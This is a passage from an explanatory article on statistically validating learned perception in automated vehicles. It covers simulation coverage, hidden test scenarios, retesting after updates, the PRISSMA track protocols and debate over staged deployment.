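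If the software meets the limit in every condition, it also meets it overall, so the manufacturer does not need to know how common fog is. But with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 20 conditions, the manufacturer would need about 600,000 independent trials without a failure. It also could not assume that a pass in one condition applies to another. When Patel and Jung applied settings chosen in clear weather to rain, the average share of accepted detections that were false rose from 9 to 17 percent, against a limit of 10 percent. They had only 24 daytime recordings with rain, and these also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole increase.

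### Conditions nobody thought to simulate

These calculations cover only the conditions on the tester's list. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves an unlisted condition, such as a person in a costume or a road surface that reflects the sky, and the software fails in half of these encounters. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, more than a third of the 0.14 percent calculated above. Running more simulations will not reveal these failures if the simulator cannot produce the conditions that cause them.

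Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that coverage figures also leave the remaining risk unknown, even when coverage is complete, because they count the conditions tested without estimating how often the car will fail. The number of faults found is no better a guide. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of such faults without making the product noticeably safer, and ordinary driving might still reveal one that matters much more.

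Recordings from ordinary roads can give a rough idea of how much is missing from the list. Engineers sort the encounters into types and count the types that occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides this count by the total number of encounters to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. If 30 types occur once in 10,000 encounters, that chance is about 0.3 percent. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it does not show whether new types would be dangerous.

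### Known tests and hidden tests

A developer can tune software to a test without training on it. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 scenes, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 percent. Each version will fail ten times on average, but by luck the best will probably fail only four or five times. If the company picks that version and reports its score, the failure rate will seem to be about half its true value. To get a fair estimate, the company has to test the chosen version on new scenes.

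Regnier and colleagues expect that AI systems will learn any published catalogue of critical scenarios. They propose that the approval authority's technical experts give the manufacturer secret, randomised scenarios at the limits of the operational design domain to run in its own simulations. The scenarios stop being secret once the manufacturer has run them, so the experts would need new ones for each software version, ideally generated after the manufacturer has frozen the software.

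Hidden scenarios do not prevent tuning to the simulator itself. A detector may have learned to recognise the uniform fog of one simulator, and it will then do well in every new scene with that fog. A second simulator or real recordings would be a better check.

The tester's independence matters in choosing test data as well as in judging the results. Wiesbrock notes that if testers make their cases by altering the developer's training data, they cannot detect a bias in that data. If the developer photographed few people in wheelchairs, the tests will also include few. He wants testers to treat the software as a black box, write their own description of the operational design domain, and draw test cases from it in realistic proportions.

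### Retesting after a software update

Engineers usually correct a neural network by retraining it, which can make it worse in other conditions, as happened to the traffic-cone detector in snow. The 30,000 failure-free trials therefore apply only to the old version. Developers can save some effort by running both versions on the same scenes and looking for failures that occur only in the new one. If they find none in 30,000 independent scenes, the update has probably added fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. If years of driving had shown that the old version failed less than once in a million encounters, the limit they could claim for the new version's failure rate would be about 100 times higher, unless they could show that the update left perception unchanged.

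According to Regnier and colleagues, manufacturers generally validate a version and then freeze it for one or three years. Faster updates leave less time to gather evidence. In slides on type approval and software, Habibovic lists the traditional one-time approval of vehicles as a problem because it does not capture later changes. Manufacturers can repeat virtual tests automatically for each version, which is one of the strongest arguments for virtual testing. They can reserve the track for old failures, close calls and a new random sample. If they also change the camera or the image processor, they have to validate the simulator again.

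### Choosing the physical tests

A test track cannot supply 30,000 trials, so track tests are mainly useful for checking the simulator and covering what it leaves out. Cases close to failure are a good place to start. Suppose the simulator predicts a car's stopping point correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between predicted and real stopping points. If the simulated car stops 0.3 metres short of a pedestrian, the real car has about a 27 percent chance of hitting her. If it stops 3 metres short, the chance is practically zero, so a track test of that case would reveal much less.

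Testers can also look for scenarios in which simulators disagree, since a physical test can show which one is right. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, full agreement on failures is likely to become harder to reach as the simulators become more diverse. In a related approach, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many results from a cheap substitute system with a few from the real one to predict which scenario is worth testing next.

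Testers also need to run a random sample of simulated passes on the track. If all 20 cases in a sample pass, the real failure rate among simulated passes is probably below 13.9 percent. A sample of that size can expose a very bad simulator but is far too small to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers should keep these results separate from the results of cases chosen for their difficulty, since only the random sample can support an estimate of the failure rate.

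Pairing real drives with simulated copies helps more when the simulator closely follows reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) used 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each, and 781 additional simulated runs to estimate the closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the 138 pairs would give at most the precision of 184 real drives, however many simulated runs were added. The experiment measured a distance that every drive provides, but failures are rare and may be the cases in which simulation and reality differ most.

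Finally, some effects are missing from every simulator the manufacturer has. These might include spray from a lorry, a greasy film on the windscreen or a camera mount that bends in the heat. Engineers should list these effects and test them physically, even if the virtual results are excellent. The tests need real parts, such as the camera mounted behind a windscreen.

### The PRISSMA approval-test protocols

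Regnier and colleagues' protocols come from PRISSMA, the French research project whose camera tests were described earlier. The protocols begin with a safety audit to find a vehicle's likely weak points. Virtual tests then cover dangerous and complex scenarios, track tests cover critical scenarios and the limits of the operational design domain, and open-road drives provide a final check. The choice between virtual and physical tests also depends on cost, on whether the manufacturer will supply working models of its software, and on time, because a virtual test can take longer to prepare than a track test.

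The track protocols, drafted for trials in early 2023, adapt Euro NCAP scenarios, such as a child who runs out from behind an obstruction:

| Purpose | What changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | 10 |
| Robustness | The child's speed, a backpack, a yellow jacket, or a strong light facing the car | Not stated |
| Anticipation | The child stands at the edge of the crossing, or the obstruction is gone | 2 |
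| Overfitting | New situations, such as two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides | 2 |

The repeatability tests are useful because the researchers had already seen ordinary emergency braking systems give different results in identical tests. The overfitting tests are a good idea but much too small. Two passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent, and ten passes with a rate of up to 26 percent. It would be better to create thousands of unfamiliar scenarios virtually and repeat a random few on the track.

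The choice of vehicles was another weakness. The plan included a prototype from the company NEXYAD, a Valeo delivery robot and a Volkswagen Golf with predictive cruise control. The researchers say the Golf's predictive function does not use machine learning, so testing it would help little in working out how to approve a learned system. The document sets out the plan and does not report how the vehicles performed.

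### Eriksson's criticism and the case for staged deployment

In an article published in November 2026, Eriksson argues that the EU's approval rules for automated vehicles never resolve the uncertainty about how the vehicles will behave. Laboratory inspections cannot fully reveal this behaviour, partly because it emerges from encounters with other road users in an open environment. In his analysis, regulators have responded by limiting where the vehicles may operate, testing what they do instead of how their components work, and relying more on road tests and monitoring after sale. He argues that this removes the boundary between testing and use, and makes the public the subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

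No manufacturer will drive 600 million kilometres before approval, and virtual tests cannot replace that driving if nobody knows how accurate the simulator is for rare events. Fernández Llorca (2024) lists unpredictability and opacity among the new uncertainties that AI brings to vehicles.

The best reply is that no approval process could remove this uncertainty, so the sensible course is to limit the harm while learning from use. Suppose a car has an undiscovered fault that causes a dangerous failure once every million kilometres, and each car drives 50,000 kilometres a year. A fleet of 100 cars would have about five such failures in its first year, and a fleet of 100,000 would have about 5,000. Starting with the small fleet gives engineers a chance to find the fault before it does most of its damage. If automated cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, delaying their introduction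 would also mean more crashes.

Real use also produces evidence quickly. Timbro's *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* (2026), a report from a Swedish think tank that wants Sweden to catch up in using self-driving cars, gives a figure of more than half a million paid robotaxi trips a week in the US. If a type of failure did not occur in 500,000 independent trips, its rate would probably be below 1 in 170,000 trips. That limit would apply only to the same software in similar places, and a robotaxi's record in a sunny American city is weak evidence of how it would perform in fog in northern Europe.

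This reply depends on monitoring that works. A crash is easy to record, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement may record nothing unusual. Manufacturers can look for hard braking, disagreements between sensors and objects that appear suddenly, then have people check a random sample of uneventful driving. Avenoso (2026), who heads the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's safety monitoring systems have not kept up with vehicle software. The article is about cars with a supervising driver, and the problem would be more serious without one.

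Each stage of expansion also has to depend on the monitoring results. The EU has mostly limited approvals to small series, but Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, is preparing for approvals without a limit on numbers from around 2027. It expects these to remain restricted to particular uses and areas. If fleets grow on a fixed timetable regardless of the results, Eriksson's description of an experiment on the public is fair. Regulators could answer part of his criticism by deciding in advance how many failures would stop an expansion and by publishing the results, but they would still be exposing pedestrians to a risk without their consent.
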